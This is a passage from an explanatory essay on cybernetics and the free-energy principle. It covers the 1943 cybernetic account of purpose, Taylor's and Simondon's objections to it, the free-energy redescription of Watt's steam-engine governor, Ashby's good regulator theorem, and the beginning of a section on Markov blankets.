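# The free-energy principle, Levin's continuum of cognition and the old claim that machines and organisms are alike

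## What cybernetics equated, and why Simondon refused it

The free-energy principle is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that one can describe any system that persists as minimising a single quantity, variational free energy, which is a computable upper bound on how improbable the system's observations are under a model. The biologist Michael Levin leads the diverse intelligence research programme, which looks for degrees of cognition in cells, tissues, organisms, machines and hybrids of these. Both describe living and non-living things in one vocabulary, as cybernetics did before them. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, took shape in the United States in the 1940s around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Its central idea was that self-regulating machines and living beings are purposive in the same sense, because both work by feedback. This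 claim, the cybernetic equivalence, met objections almost at once, and in 1958 the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon rejected it in two works on machines and on living individuals. The dispute is about whether a shared vocabulary gives a reason to call something an agent, or only describes feedback in new words.

### Feedback as purpose

A room thermostat is the usual example of feedback. Someone turns a dial to the target temperature, or set-point, of 20 degrees. A strip made of two metals bends as the air cools, and at 19.5 degrees it closes a switch that starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip straightens, and at 20.5 degrees the switch opens again, so the boiler's own heat turns the boiler off. Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback, because a measured deviation from the target produces an action that reduces the deviation. In positive feedback the returning signal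 adds to the original one, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker.

Whether the device reduces its error depends on how strongly it corrects. Suppose a controller measures an error *e* and applies a correction of *k* times that error, so that the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5 the error halves at every step. With *k* = 1.5 the controller overshoots, so the error changes sign each time, but it still halves in size. With *k* = 2.5 each overshoot is one and a half times as large as the one before.

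In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used this piece of engineering to define purpose. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns, which had to forecast where a plane would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

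The three men define behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, and they ignore what the entity is made of and how its parts fit together. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it is guided by the remaining error, the gap between the object's present state and the goal. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to require a future state to cause a present one. The error exists in the present, so this version of teleology avoids that objection.

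They deny that every machine is purposeful. A clock runs in good order but toward no final condition, and a gun serves its owner's purpose without having one. A torpedo that seeks its target is another matter, and they call it intrinsically purposeful. From these distinctions Rosenblueth and colleagues build a ranking:

| Kind of behaviour | What decides it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object supplies none of the energy | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
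| Active, purposeless | The object supplies energy but heads for no final condition | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal corrects the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback | Signals from the goal correct the movement as it goes on | An amoeba following a source |
| Predictive, first order | The object extrapolates one path | A cat running to where the mouse will be |
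| Predictive, second order | The object extrapolates two paths | Throwing a stone at a moving target |
| Predictive, higher orders | Further extrapolations | Shooting with a sling or a bow |

The scheme is not quite consistent. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also says that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, which would leave no category for the snake, whose strike is purposeful but not guided by feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, suggests resolving this by saying that a signal from the goal starts every purposeful act but continues to modulate only the teleological ones.

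The ranking includes both machines and animals. A thermostat ranks with the amoeba, and a working gun predictor would have ranked with the cat. Rosenblueth and colleagues conclude that the same behavioural analysis applies to both groups at any level of complexity, and that they have so far found no qualitative difference that would call for separate methods. The 1943 claim equates only their behaviour. Internally, they say, machines and organisms differ deeply. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, and machines largely of metal. An eye takes in a whole scene at once with some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods, while a television receiver scans it point by point.

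The comparison did lead to a hypothesis about the brain. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, until the water spills. A machine that over-corrects does the same, as in the case of *k* = 2.5 above. Because of this likeness, the three men proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

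Their caution did not last. Looking back on the group's early meetings, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described feedback as applicable to all problems of regulation and goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". At the seventh of the cyberneticians' Macy conferences, the physiologist Ralph Gerard remarked that they had begun in an "as if" spirit and then moved to an "is" idiom, without saying anything very different (Nahas quotes him at length). An "as if" description fits a system's behaviour, but its terms need not name parts of the system. Most of the disputes over cybernetics, and many of those over Friston, are about the move from "as if" to "is".

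### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the original essay's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), published in the same journal. If behaviour is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, then a perfectly static object behaves whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the 1943 essay uses only once and doesn't define. In ordinary speech, two things correlate if they stand in some mutual relationship, and any two things do.

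Together, these remarks leave a definition that excludes very little. A stone that rolls down a hill ends in a definite spatial relation to the valley floor, and an observer could interpret its roll as directed there. Only the requirement that purposeful behaviour be active excludes the stone. But Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their reply to Taylor, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, revised the scheme to allow passive purposeful behaviour, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. It is hard to see what then excludes the stone, and Taylor seems to have won the argument on this point.

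He also objected that the definition was too narrow, as Nahas also recounts. King Arthur's knights sought the Holy Grail, but they could not have been approaching a correlation with it, because there is no Grail. A definition that ties every goal to an object in the surroundings includes compass needles but excludes much human striving.

The narrower notion, control by error, stands up to criticism rather better. Taylor restated it loosely, saying that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. A stretched spring nearly meets that description. But a thermostat, unlike a spring, has a sensor, a reference value, and a separate source of power that the error switches on and off. Ernst von Glasersfeld, a later theorist sympathetic to cybernetics, thought many of Taylor's objections justified in retrospect, but also held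 that Taylor had misunderstood feedback. According to von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, the exchange was really about whether talk of purpose adds anything once one has explained a device by ordinary prior causes. Even if one tightens the notion of feedback until it admits thermostats and excludes stones, a critic may still ask what one learns about the thermostat by calling it purposive.

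### Simondon's refusal

Simondon knew the cybernetic literature well. Nahas finds evidence that he had read the transcripts of the Macy conferences, which few of his French contemporaries had read. His two works of 1958 were a book on machines and a doctoral thesis on individuation, the process by which an individual comes into being. The thesis was published only later, in parts.

*On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (Simondon, 1958) begins by comparing an early petrol engine with a later one. In the early engine, each part does its own job at its own moment and otherwise does not interact with the others. The fins on the cylinder head only shed heat. In the later engine, the fins also serve as ribs that keep the head from deforming under the pressure of the gas. Because the ribs stiffen the head, it can be thinner, and a thinner head cools better. Simondon calls this development,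 in which a machine's parts come to serve several mutually supporting functions, concretization. An air-cooled engine is more concrete than a water-cooled one with a pump, because the air-cooled engine sheds heat simply by running, whereas the pump is a separate system that can fail on its own.

Simondon accepts that as a machine becomes more concrete, it comes to resemble a natural object and can be studied by observation, as natural objects are. But he thinks the weakness of cybernetics is its "initial postulate" that living beings and self-regulating technical objects are identical. Living beings "are concrete to begin with", while machines only tend toward concreteness. Every machine retains some abstraction, some part that corresponds to a separate idea in its designer's mind, so even the latest machine in a series is not the equal of an organism.

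Simondon generalises from the engines and vacuum tubes of his day, and a tendency that had not reached its limit by 1958 might still reach it. He also argues that, in most cases, physical causes could not have brought about concretization without a purpose that living human beings had thought out. But that reason concerns where machines come from, and a few pages earlier he says that artificiality does not depend on origin. His example there is a double flower from a greenhouse, bred to give petals and no seed. It is alive but artificial, because it could not keep itself going without the gardener. By that standard, artificiality depends on how much human upkeep a thing needs, which is a matter of degree, and the standard itself does not rule out a made thing that needs none.

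Simondon separately argues that full automatism is a rather low degree of technical perfection, although it was natural in the 1950s to rank machines by how automatic they were. The maker of a fully automatic machine has to fix its course in advance, and so gives up uses it might otherwise have had. He criticises car manufacturers for fitting servo-mechanisms where the driver's own strength was ample, and for dropping the starting crank as old-fashioned, which left the driver dependent on a charged battery. They sold both changes as progress. For Simondon, a better machine keeps a margin of indetermination, a range within which its operation stays open, so that information from outside can alter what it does. Human beings, as living interpreters, make sense of that information and relate the open machines to one another. On his view, someone who compares an organism with an automaton has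 therefore picked the wrong machine. He also denies that automata form a species at all, since he sees only technical objects with various degrees of automatism.

Simondon's most direct argument against the equivalence, in his thesis on individuation, compares a crystal with a living thing. A supersaturated solution is metastable, meaning that it is stable for now but contains enough unresolved energy to change into a new order. When a seed is added, the solution crystallises around it and gives off heat. The crystal grows at its edge until the solution runs out. In Nahas's account of the comparison, an organism instead keeps itself metastable, so it can go on forming itself throughout its interior as well as at its boundary. Simondon regards a system in stable equilibrium as "a dead system", because it has used up its potential and nothing further can happen in it. An organism uses the constancy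 that regulators maintain to develop further, and will abandon one equilibrium for another when it has to.

A supplementary note to the thesis applies this to regulators, in a passage that Alombert reprints in *La question de la technique chez Gilbert Simondon*. Simondon writes that in a self-regulating machine, a signal of the difference between the goal and the result returns to the controls and sets off an operation that reduces the difference. In a living individual, the signal that matters marks a mismatch between two sets of ends, one already built into the individual's structure and the other latent in information that it has taken in and cannot yet accommodate. Calculation cannot close this gap, because the individual is itself one of the terms of the problem. It has to change its structure, and its aims may change with it. Simondon calls such a change a conversion. He says the best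 calculating machine has less reality than an ignorant slave, because the slave can revolt. A machine can break down in ways that look like madness, but it does not change its ends by breaking down.

Simondon anticipates the objection that a machine might adjust its own goal-seeking mechanisms as it runs. He answers that such a machine feeds the results of earlier stages into later ones, which adapts it more and more closely to one environment and shrinks its margin of indetermination. He calls this *dressage*, the training one gives an animal, and contrasts it with learning, which leaves a being able to cope with more environments than before.

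Simondon's argument has two weaknesses. First, he says that an automaton never changes its structure, and that this structure fixes in advance what kind of information it can acquire. That was a fair description of the calculating machines he had in mind. It is much less obviously true of a program whose internal parameters all change as it learns, although the objective of the learning may not change. Second, his examples of conversion are human. If changing one's purposes is what marks an individual, a bacterium may not qualify, and then his distinction does not separate living things from machines. The crystal argument applies better to bacteria, since a bacterium does maintain the conditions for its own further growth. But that argument is about how a thing maintains itself, and it shows nothing directly about purposes.

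Simondon does not explain life by a special force, as vitalists do. He describes crystals and organisms with the same physical concepts, and places the difference between them in how their process of formation continues. He also allows that metastable states in nature may have played a part in the origin of life. Nor does he reject all of cybernetics, which he credits with the "immense merit" of being the first inductive study of technical objects. He took the notion of information, which is central to his own philosophy, largely from Wiener and his colleagues, and later invited Wiener to speak at a conference on information. In the passage that Alombert reprints, he grants that life includes automatic functions, self-regulation and homeostasis (the holding steady of internal conditions), so an automaton may be the functional equivalent of life, though he says it is never the functional equivalent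 of an individual.

Simondon even explained when a comparison between man and machine is sound. In a 1953 essay, also among Alombert's extracts, he observes that a calculating machine works in binary, which a person would find very hard, while a person works in decimal, which would make a large machine unwieldy. Both get the right answer, so they perform equivalent functions by different operations, but this doesn't imply that they are alike in other respects. *Technical Mentality* (Simondon, 2009), published in English long after his death, makes a similar point about explanatory schemas in general: they can be applied to different regions of reality because they assume nothing about the nature of what is acting. Rosenblueth and colleagues could have accepted that in 1943, but Simondon's objection is to the "is" idiom.

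### Four questions for the later cases

Simondon was writing about Wiener's generation, so one cannot cite him for the claim that Friston's or Levin's work revives the cybernetic equivalence, which is a later interpretation. The clearest connections to cybernetics are in Friston's and Levin's own writing, where Friston draws on the British cybernetician Ross Ashby and Levin uses the 1943 ranking. Nahas traces other lines of influence, from the 1943 essay to the biologist Ernst Mayr's idea of a genetic program, and from later cybernetics to autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that living systems are networks that produce themselves. Work influenced by cybernetics need not accept the equivalence, however. Maturana and Varela, for example, adopted much of the cyberneticians' mechanistic language and used it to argue that living and non-living machines differ in kind.

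Each present-day framework therefore needs to be checked separately to see whether it repeats the old equation. The nine cases below range from a steam-engine governor to AI agents built on language models. The four questions used to compare them were written for this reference and draw on the arguments above. Neither Taylor nor Simondon proposed them as a set, and most cases are relevant to only some of them.

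*Does the description fit a governor equally well?* This question comes from Taylor. A governor closes a steam engine's throttle as the engine speeds up, and is one of the simplest examples of negative feedback. If a description of a cell or a brain fits the governor just as well, it may still be true and useful, but it gives no more reason to call the cell or brain an agent than to call the governor one.

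The analysis also raises the question of who draws the boundary around the system. The 1943 essay begins with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings for study", and the person studying it does the abstracting. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose criticism Nahas discusses alongside Simondon's, saw a problem with this. When a pilot steers a ship, we locate the purpose in the pilot. In the cybernetic analysis, the purpose belongs to the whole loop of sensing and steering, and it still would if an automatic device replaced the pilot. Simondon, too, held that we can't take the individual as given and then ask what it does, because an organism is continually making itself into an individual. So it matters whether a system produces and maintains its own boundary or an analyst chose it.

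Another question is *who sets the norm*, the standard by which a state counts as success or failure. The householder sets it for a thermostat by turning the dial, and Mayr observed that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target. Jonas argued that the cerebellar patient's swinging hand is a failure because the patient wants to drink, while the same oscillation in a machine is a failure only for whoever wanted the machine to do something else. Simondon's conversion is the extreme case, in which a being revises the standard itself.

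The last test is whether the description led to a new result. The best answer to a critic who thinks purpose is superfluous is a finding that nobody would have reached without it. The cyberneticians had one candidate, their proposal about the cerebellum, which physiologists could test. A redescription that leads to no experiment, prediction or design may be harmless, but it gives nobody a reason to prefer the new words to the old. Even a positive result would not show that the machine has a purpose, because an analogy with an over-correcting machine can suggest a good experiment on the cerebellum whether or not the machine has one.

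## A steam-engine governor described as an inferring agent

James Watt's centrifugal governor regulates a steam engine with a pair of metal balls on a spinning shaft. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder made it famous among cognitive scientists as a device that controls an engine well without representing anything about it. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) described the governor in the language Friston uses for brains. They wrote down a model of the engine "for" the governor, derived equations for perception and action from it, and arrived at an equation engineers already had. They concluded that the model belonged to them and not to the governor.

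### Surprise and free energy

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It has a prior, which gives each cause *x* a probability before any observation, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each observation *y* under each cause. Multiplying the two gives the joint probability *p*(*y*, *x*). Surprise is a technical term for −ln *p*(*y*), the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under the model.

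Friston connects surprise with survival. *First principles in the life sciences* (Colombo and Wright, 2018) reconstructs his argument step by step and retells an example he devised with Klaas Stephan. An ordinary snowflake drifts with the air until it melts, but one with wings could stay at an altitude where the air is cold enough to keep it frozen. Anything that persists spends most of its time in a narrow range of states. Observations from outside that range are improbable, and therefore surprising, for a thing of its kind, so it stays within the range by avoiding them.

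Surprise is often too hard to compute, because *p*(*y*) is a sum over every possible cause of the observation. Variational free energy gets around this with a provisional guess about the causes, a probability distribution *q*(*x*):

*F* = ⟨ln *q*(*x*) − ln *p*(*y*, *x*)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over *q*. Since *p*(*y*, *x*) equals *p*(*x* | *y*) times *p*(*y*), the same quantity splits into a divergence and a surprise:

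*F* = *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *y*)] − ln *p*(*y*)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the posterior *p*(*x* | *y*), the estimate that Bayes' rule gives after the observation. Because *D* is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal only when the guess is exactly the posterior.

Suppose a householder's model allows for two causes, a warm room with probability 0.8 and a cold room with probability 0.2. The thermometer reads low in 10% of warm rooms and 90% of cold ones. A low reading then has a probability of 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 and a surprise of about 1.35. If the householder sees a low reading and still thinks the room is 80% likely to be warm, free energy is about 1.86. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cold room is now 0.69, and adopting that belief lowers free energy to 1.35, the lowest that a change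 of belief can make it. But the householder can light the boiler, and once the thermometer no longer reads low, the surprise of the new reading is only about 0.30.

### Preferences as expectations

Active inference describes perception and action as these two ways of reducing free energy. Perception changes the guess, which reduces the divergence, while action changes the observations, which reduces the surprise itself. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) adds learning, which changes the model's parameters. Some versions also choose plans by the free energy they are expected to produce, but the governor needs none of this.

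The formula for free energy has no separate term for what an agent wants. In the example, a low reading is surprising only because the model gives warm rooms a probability of 0.8. If the model made cold rooms more likely, the low reading would be unsurprising and the mathematics would not favour lighting the boiler. *Scaling active inference* (2019) states that an agent's goals and desires enter the generative model as prior preferences for favourable observations. The agent's preference for warmth is therefore represented as an expectation of warmth, which the agent acts to fulfil.

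Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, points out that this is an odd use of the word "expectation". Someone under a scalding shower has excellent evidence for the hypothesis "I am under a shower that is too hot", and any experiment will confirm it. A bather who only wanted the truth could stop there. For him to turn the tap, the model has to assign so low a probability to being scalded that he changes the water and keeps the hypothesis of a comfortable shower. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who is invested in one theory, that he is alive, and manipulates the world until the evidence agrees. Such an agent needs a prior that describes a good world, which it could not get just by recording the statistics of the actual world. A governor gets its prior from an engineer, whereas in Bruineberg's account people get theirs from evolution and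 development for body temperature, and from parents and teachers for much of what they do.

### How the governor works

Gears connect the engine's flywheel to an upright spindle that carries two balls on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage closes the steam valve. As it slows, they sink and the valve reopens. Write *ψ* for the angle between an arm and the vertical, *ω* for the speed of the flywheel, and *n* for the gear ratio, so that the spindle turns at *nω*. The arm obeys

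d²*ψ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² sin *ψ* cos *ψ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *ψ* − (*b*/*m*) d*ψ*/d*t*

where the three terms represent the outward swing, gravity, and friction. The length of the arm is *l*, the mass of a ball is *m*, and *b* is a friction constant. The engine obeys

*I* d*ω*/d*t* = *k* cos *ψ* − *G*

where *I* is the flywheel's moment of inertia, *G* is the torque of the load, and *k* relates the height of the balls to the torque of the engine.

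At equilibrium, the torque of the engine balances the load, so cos *ψ*₀ = *G*/*k*, and the spindle's speed satisfies (*nω*₀)² = *g*/(*l* cos *ψ*₀). If *G*/*k* = 0.5, *l* = 0.2 metres and *g* = 9.8 m/s², the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns at about 9.9 radians per second, or 95 turns a minute.

Engineers usually study small deviations from this equilibrium, for which the engine's equation becomes a straight proportion:

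dΔ*ω*/d*t* = −sin *ψ*₀ (*k*/*I*) Δ*ψ*

With *k*/*I* = 2 and the arm 0.1 radians (nearly 6 degrees) too high, the simplified equation gives −0.866 × 2 × 0.1, so the engine slows at about 0.17 radians per second squared. The full equation gives 0.18, so the simplification adds little error near equilibrium.

### From free energy to the engine's equation

The generative model that Baltieri and colleagues wrote for the governor has two lines:

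*ψ* = *x* + *z*

*x*′ = −*α*(*x* − *ψ*₀) + *w*

The arm angle *ψ* serves as the observation. It equals a hidden state of the engine, *x*, plus noise *z*. The hidden state returns to the resting angle *ψ*₀ at a rate *α*, apart from random disturbances *w*. The second line contains the preference. To say that the governor "wants" its arms at 60 degrees, one writes a model in which they tend to return to that angle.

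If both kinds of noise follow a bell curve, and the guess about *x* is represented by its most likely value *μ*, free energy reduces to

*F* ≈ ½[*π*₁(*ψ* − *μ*)² + *π*₂(*μ*′ + *α*(*μ* − *ψ*₀))² − ln(*π*₁*π*₂)]

The squares appear because the logarithm of a bell curve is a negative squared distance. One error is the gap between the observed angle and the estimate. The other is the gap between the estimated rate of change, *μ*′, and the rate the model implies. The weights *π*₁ and *π*₂ are precisions, the inverses of the noise variances, so an error counts more when the noise is assumed to be small.

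The estimate and the action *a* then both move downhill on *F*. Near equilibrium one can set *μ*′ to zero, which leaves

d*μ*/d*t* = *λ*₁[*π*₁(*ψ* − *μ*) − *π*₂*α*²(*μ* − *ψ*₀)]

d*a*/d*t* = −*λ*₂ (∂*ψ*/∂*a*) *π*₁(*ψ* − *μ*)

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the speed of descent and ∂*ψ*/∂*a*, the action gain, is the change in arm angle per unit of action. The observation pulls the estimate one way and the resting angle pulls it the other. Whatever gap remains between observation and estimate drives the action.

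The parameter *α* decides which pull wins. Let *π*₁ = 2 and *π*₂ = 1, and hold the arm 0.1 radians above its resting angle. With *α* = 20, the estimate settles only 0.0005 radians above the resting angle, so almost the whole deviation is left for action to correct. With *α* = 0.1, the estimate settles within 0.0005 radians of the observed angle, and there is almost nothing left to act on. Depending on one number, then, the same equations describe a regulator or a passive observer. Baltieri and colleagues make *α* very large. The estimate becomes equal to *ψ*₀ and drops out, leaving

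d*a*/d*t* = −*λ*₂ (∂*ψ*/∂*a*) *π*₁(*ψ* − *ψ*₀)

Finally, they set *λ*₂ to 1, the precision *π*₁ to *k*/*I*, and the action gain to sin *ψ*₀. The right-hand side becomes −sin *ψ*₀ (*k*/*I*)Δ*ψ*, which is the engineers' equation with the action in place of the engine's speed. For an arm 0.1 radians too high, it again equals −0.17.

### What the match depends on

Baltieri and colleagues chose the precision and the action gain to make the equations match. They acknowledge that the gain need only be positive for the feedback to work and that they chose sin *ψ*₀ for convenience. Taken literally, setting the precision to *k*/*I* means that a heavier flywheel makes the governor's measurement of its own arm less reliable, though a flywheel does not make the arm's angle harder to measure. The gain is also artificial. If the action is the engine's speed and the gears are one to one, the resting angle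 in the example rises by about 0.12 radians for each extra radian per second, whereas sin *ψ*₀ is 0.87. Only the product of the three constants affects the result, so one could use 0.12 and raise the precision to compensate, and the match therefore cannot confirm any of the individual values.

The same steps also work for anything that returns to a resting value at a rate proportional to its distance from it, such as a marble sliding to the bottom of a bowl of syrup. Unlike a thermostat, the marble has no sensor or separate source of power, so the free-energy description is looser than the engineer's notion of negative feedback. It also has the fault that Taylor found in the 1943 definition of purpose. Baltieri and colleagues themselves worry that virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction error, and that the theory may therefore explain little about cognitive systems.

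The derivation also yields only the engine's equation, not the arm's, which a designer needs to determine whether the governor will work. Together, the two equations show that the engine settles only if *b*/*m* is greater than 2*G*/(*Iω*₀), which in the example, with one-to-one gears, is about 0.2 per second. With less friction the arms overshoot, the valve over-corrects, and the swings grow, as they do in the hand of the patient with a damaged cerebellum. Baltieri and colleagues assume in a footnote that the parameters meet the usual stability criteria, so their redescription relies on the engineers' result and adds no new one about governors.

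In another footnote, Baltieri and colleagues remark that the engine, normally seen as the thing the governor controls, could equally be treated as the "agent", acting to control its observations of an "environment" that consists of the governor. This reading fits the equation they recovered, which describes how the engine's speed changes. They suggest that a definition of agency based on an asymmetry between agent and environment might settle which one is the agent, and leave that for later work. Friston has a statistical criterion for boundaries, the Markov blanket, but the governor derivation doesn't use it.

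The norm also comes from outside. Since cos *ψ*₀ = *G*/*k*, the resting angle depends on the load. If the mill owner connects more looms and *G*/*k* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the arms settle at 53 degrees instead of 60, and the spindle slows from 9.9 to about 9.0 radians per second. In the language of active inference, adding looms changed the governor's preferred angle from 60 degrees to 53. A body that stays at 37 °C in all weathers is different because the weather doesn't change its preferred temperature, although the same notation can express both preferences.

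### Ashby and the good regulator

In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), the neuroscientist Anil Seth traces Friston's principle to Ashby's cybernetics. Ashby held that an organism must keep its "essential variables", such as blood sugar and blood pressure, within limits. To illustrate this, he built the homeostat, a machine made of four interconnected units, each with a needle that showed whether the unit was stable. When a needle moved too far from the centre, its unit changed its electrical connections at random until the whole machine settled again. The homeostat therefore had ordinary feedback, like a governor's, and a second level of feedback that reorganised the first when it failed. Colombo and Wright observe that for both Friston and Ashby, survival means staying within a narrow region of the states a system could be in.

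Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) states that a successful controller must be able to enter at least as many states as the system it controls. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) goes further. In the paper, the system's state and the regulator's action jointly determine an outcome, and the best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which is their average surprise. If a regulator's actions in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so that regulator is not the best. All the actions a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator can be simplified by always taking just one of them. The simplified regulator follows a rule that assigns exactly one action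 to each state of the system. This result is the good regulator theorem, in which "model" means only such a rule.

The title claims more than this. Someone who heats a cottage on cold days by tossing a coin to choose between coal and wood, which warm it equally well, keeps the temperature as steady as it can be. But the state of the cottage does not determine the action, so this regulator is not a model. Conant and Ashby admit such cases and call them unnecessarily complex. Using entropy to measure success is also a problem. Their own example of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, and a hunter who always misses produces outcomes just as uniform as one who always hits. They first define regulation using a set of good outcomes, but their proof does not use that set. Friston's average surprise is also an entropy, and it needs a prior to specify the goal.

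Conant and Ashby called control by error, the method Watt's governor uses, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must occur before the regulator can respond. In a cow, by contrast, sensors in the skin trigger heat production when cold air streams past, and the brain's temperature rises without falling first. The theorem covers both kinds of regulator, but in a weaker sense for control by error, where the regulator's actions merely follow from the states of the system.

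The governor does not have an internal model in the stricter sense used by control engineers. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) discusses the good regulator theorem alongside the internal model principle of the 1970s, which states that a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them. To cancel a constant change in load completely, a controller needs a part that accumulates error over time. Watt's governor has no such part, so the extra looms slowed the engine permanently.

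Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. Learning does not appear in their proof, however. Other writers have cited the theorem in support of machine consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) replies that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, yet no one concludes that it is conscious.

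Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that does hold for every good regulator, but it requires an observer. The observer chooses which states count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. A device is a good regulator if there is some set of joint states of device and environment, all of them good, that the pair never leaves once inside. For each state of the device, the observer can list the states of the environment that occur with it in that set, and call the list the device's "belief". These beliefs always change consistently, as they would for a reasoner who knew how the environment works, saw the same sensor readings, and sometimes forgot details. So an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model.

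Virgo and colleagues add that the model may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of doors, but it has only one state, so its "belief" never changes and amounts to the proposition that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that depend at every step on what she has found out. Watt's governor falls between them, but much nearer to the doorstop. Its "belief" is that the engine's current speed lies within a certain range, which varies with the position and motion of the arms. Comparing systems by how their beliefs vary seems better than asking whether they have models, since the answer to that is always yes. But an observer still has to choose where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing that. The work began partly as an attempt to strip the technical assumptions from one of Friston's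 arguments, but Virgo and colleagues say they do not know whether their theorem has any precise relation to his principle.

### Realist and as-if readings

A generative model can be read in a realist way, as something an agent has inside it and uses, or in an as-if way, as something a scientist uses to describe the agent. Much of the literature does not distinguish the two readings. *EcoNet* (2025), which uses active inference to manage a household's energy, says that an agent "possesses (or is)" a generative model. Colombo and Wright find the same conflation in statements of the free-energy principle, some of which say that a system "can be described as" modelling its surroundings, while others say that the system itself does the modelling. Ralph Gerard noticed the same move from "as if" to "is" among the cyberneticians.

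Baltieri and colleagues defend the as-if reading. They argue that looking for their two-line model inside a governor would be a category mistake, because the noise terms *z* and *w* express an observer's uncertainty and the large value of *α* is an arbitrary assumption. They compare the model to Coulomb's law of electric force. An electron moves as the law requires, but nobody supposes that it works out its distance from the next electron and computes the force. They still value active inference as a common mathematical language for results from cybernetics, control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

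Their position faces a problem, as an argument in Colombo and Wright shows. Free-energy theorists introduced free energy because an organism could not compute surprise directly. If the organism computes nothing, and only the scientist has a calculation to do, much of the motivation for the theory disappears. Birds fly without solving the equations of aerodynamics, however hard those equations are. A scientist may still find free energy convenient, but that does not make it an imperative for living things.

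Seth is more sympathetic to realism but grants most of the point about the governor. He calls it an implicit model, since the position of the balls corresponds to the engine's output, and says it controls the engine mechanically, without explicit prediction. He thinks explicit inference is useful when one sensory state may have many causes and one cause may produce many sensory states. The householder's low reading, for instance, could come from a cold room or an unreliable thermometer, so it helps to weigh the two possibilities. The angle of a governor's arm has no such ambiguity. Seth expected brains to face such problems most of the time, but conceded in 2015 that experiments had given only circumstantial support to the idea that brains work by predicting their inputs.

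The governor shows that these free-energy equations can fit a system that has no model to act on. Some other systems plainly do contain a model, because somebody programmed it. For example, *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) pairs mechanical systems with a generative model written in software, which includes an explicit component for prior preferences. A programmer can change those preferences in the code and see what the system does. The realist reading is therefore true of that system, but that does not make the preferences the system's own, just as an adjustable spring would not give a governor preferences of its own.

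For brains, the question is open and depends on evidence that the governor cannot supply. The estimate *μ* vanished from the governor's equations once *α* was large, and no part of the mechanism corresponds to it. A realist about brains needs to find activity that follows the estimate when it differs from the sensory signal, for example when the signal stops and the animal goes on acting on what was there a moment ago. The realist also needs a way to measure the precisions separately from the behaviour they are meant to explain. A neuroscientist could then be wrong about their values, which was impossible for the governor because Baltieri and colleagues chose its precisions to fit.

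## A simulated soup of particles and the statistical boundary of a thing

The governor's equations do not specify where the governor ends and the engine begins. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) started from the boundary instead, arguing that any system with a lasting pattern of behaviour and a statistical boundary, called a Markov blanket, will appear to infer what lies outside the boundary and act to preserve itself. If so, something like life is almost inevitable wherever things interact only with their neighbours. He supported the claim with a simulation of 128 jostling particles and a proof he called heuristic. The proof has not survived in its original form, and Friston and his colleagues have since rebuilt it more than once.

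### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make what lies inside the blanket statistically independent of what lies outside. Suppose that a room is chilly on 80% of cold days and 20% of mild ones, and that its thermostat's switch is closed in 90% of chilly rooms and 10% of warm ones, whatever the weather. The switch is then closed on 74% of cold days and 26% of mild ones, so its position gives some information about the weather. But once we know that the room is chilly, the chance that the switch is closed is 90% on both cold and mild days. The weather and the switch are independent given the state of the room, which is therefore a Markov blanket between them.

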